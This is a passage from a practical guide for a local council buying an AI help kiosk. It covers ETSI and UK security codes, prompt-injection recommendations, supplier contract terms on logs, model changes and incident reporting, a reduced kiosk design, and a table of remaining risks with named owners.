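ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and create, test and maintain an incident plan and a recovery plan. It doesn't specify how long to keep logs, how often to test or how fast to respond, which is partly unavoidable in a standard that covers every kind of AI system. When the UK Government consulted on its code, respondents asked for more detail on how to implement it and doubted that the market had enough people with the skills. The government has since published an implementation guide.

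ETSI's definition of a "system operator" covers both the organisation that deploys an AI system and a business that deploys one for it under contract, so the council and its kiosk supplier could each assume that the other is keeping the incident plan.

The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) is aimed at American state and local governments. The Center's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026) lists six recommendations. Four apply equally well to a kiosk: limiting the AI's access, requiring human approval for high-impact changes, keeping an inventory of what the AI can reach, and including AI in penetration tests. The other two concern staff training and rules for employees' use of AI. The Center's information-sharing service for local governments has charged for membership since June 2025, which makes outside help harder for the smallest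 authorities to get.

### Terms for a bought-in service

The UK Government states in the playbook that the public body is always responsible for an AI system's output, even when it buys the system. The contract therefore has to give the council what it needs to exercise that responsibility.

Before signing, the council should see test results for the configuration it is buying. These should show the attack success rate and the false positive rate at the same setting, for both single questions and conversations of several turns. The council should also have the right to run its own tests and hire independent testers. UNC School of Government suggests trying the public chatbots that the supplier has already built for other local governments, which is free.

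Thirty days' notice of model changes and access to a preview would give a small team time to retest. Urgent security fixes can't wait that long, so the supplier should be able to install them immediately and notify the council the same day. The notice should also cover changes to system prompts, guardrails and the hosting company.

The council should own the logs and be able to export them itself, at any hour, in a format that ordinary software can read. If it has to request them from the supplier, it may have to wait for the supplier's helpdesk to open before it can respond to a screenshot of a conversation. The contract should also forbid the supplier from training models on residents' conversations.

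Deadlines for suppliers to report incidents have to leave the council time to act. UK data protection law gives a public body 72 hours after learning of a serious breach to report it to the regulator. If the supplier must tell the council within 24 hours of discovering a problem, and immediately if personal records are still exposed, most residents will not first learn about it from the newspapers.

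Governments are drafting standard terms of this kind. One example is *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the March version covered changes to the AI and would have overridden the seller's own terms. BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* explains that it would also have required contractors to report security incidents to the US cybersecurity agency within 72 hours and allowed the government to test their systems.

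Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that industry objected and the agency published a substantially revised proposal in June. The revision applies the requirements to every company in the language model's supply chain, including those without a direct government contract, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026). A council should copy this, since its kiosk supplier probably rents the model from another company.

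Even the federal government had to revise its terms, so a council buying one kiosk can't expect to dictate its own. Buying jointly with other councils would help. A council that can win only one concession should probably choose access to the logs, because without them it can't tell whether the supplier is keeping any of its other promises.

The contract also needs terms for leaving the supplier. The Western Australian Government asks agencies to run a timed test before launch in which they export their data, switch to another supplier or a manual process, revoke access and have the old data deleted. An operator with a single kiosk would find most problems by spending an afternoon exporting the logs and running the lobby without the model.

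### The order applied to the kiosk

The example kiosk's original design includes a scanner, appointment lookups and answers drawn from a website. The operator's first step is to determine which of these features need a language model.

Appointment lookups don't need a language model. A button on the welcome screen can open a form where visitors enter the code from their confirmation letter, and ordinary software can do the rest. Visitors can still look up their appointments, but the model has no connection to them and works only at level 2. This change costs almost nothing and removes the worst outcome in the threat table that anyone could cause by talking to the model.

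The scanner can wait until the council has tested the fixed fields, and a clerk can explain letters at the desk in the meantime. Some visitors will lose out, especially blind residents who would rather not share a letter about their debts with a clerk, so the council should set a date for reconsidering the scanner.

That leaves general questions. The kiosk could launch with just the scripted menu and the lookup button, which the council needs anyway as a fallback. After a month or two, staff will know which questions the menu can't answer. If there are many, they can add the model during staffed hours, once the index of approved pages, the limits, the output check and the log are in place. Otherwise, the council can leave the model out and save most of those 17 days a year.

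### What remains, and who accepts it

No purchase will remove the remaining risk. The Record quotes the NCSC's David C as saying that prompt injection "cannot be fully mitigated with a product or appliance". For the kiosk in its reduced form, the council would have to accept at least these risks:

| Remaining risk | Why it remains | Who accepts it | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on everyday subjects | The model makes mistakes even with correct pages | Director of customer services | More than one in 20 sampled answers is wrong, or one causes serious loss |
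| Honest questions refused | The filter can't judge intent | Director of customer services | More than one in 20 test questions on any sensitive subject |
| Occasional rude replies | Visitors will find new wording | Director of customer services | More than ten in a month |
| An appointment revealed to somebody who has seen the letter | The code doesn't prove identity | Head of the service that books the appointments | Any report of stalking or harassment |
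| A new way out of kiosk mode | Software has undiscovered flaws | Head of IT | A published flaw in the product |
| Theft of the conversation log from the supplier | The council doesn't run those systems | Chief executive | The supplier misses an incident deadline or changes its host |

The thresholds are starting points. Whoever accepts a risk should have the authority to switch the function off. The supplier shouldn't accept risks, because it has an interest in keeping the kiosk running. Nor should the IT security officer, who can advise on a risk but doesn't run the service that creates it.

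The head of service should not simply sign off the risk of showing appointments, because the harm would fall on someone else, such as a woman whose former husband opens her post. Before accepting the risk on her behalf, the head of service should ask the local women's refuge whether an opt-out would be enough, or whether the kiosk should show appointments at all.
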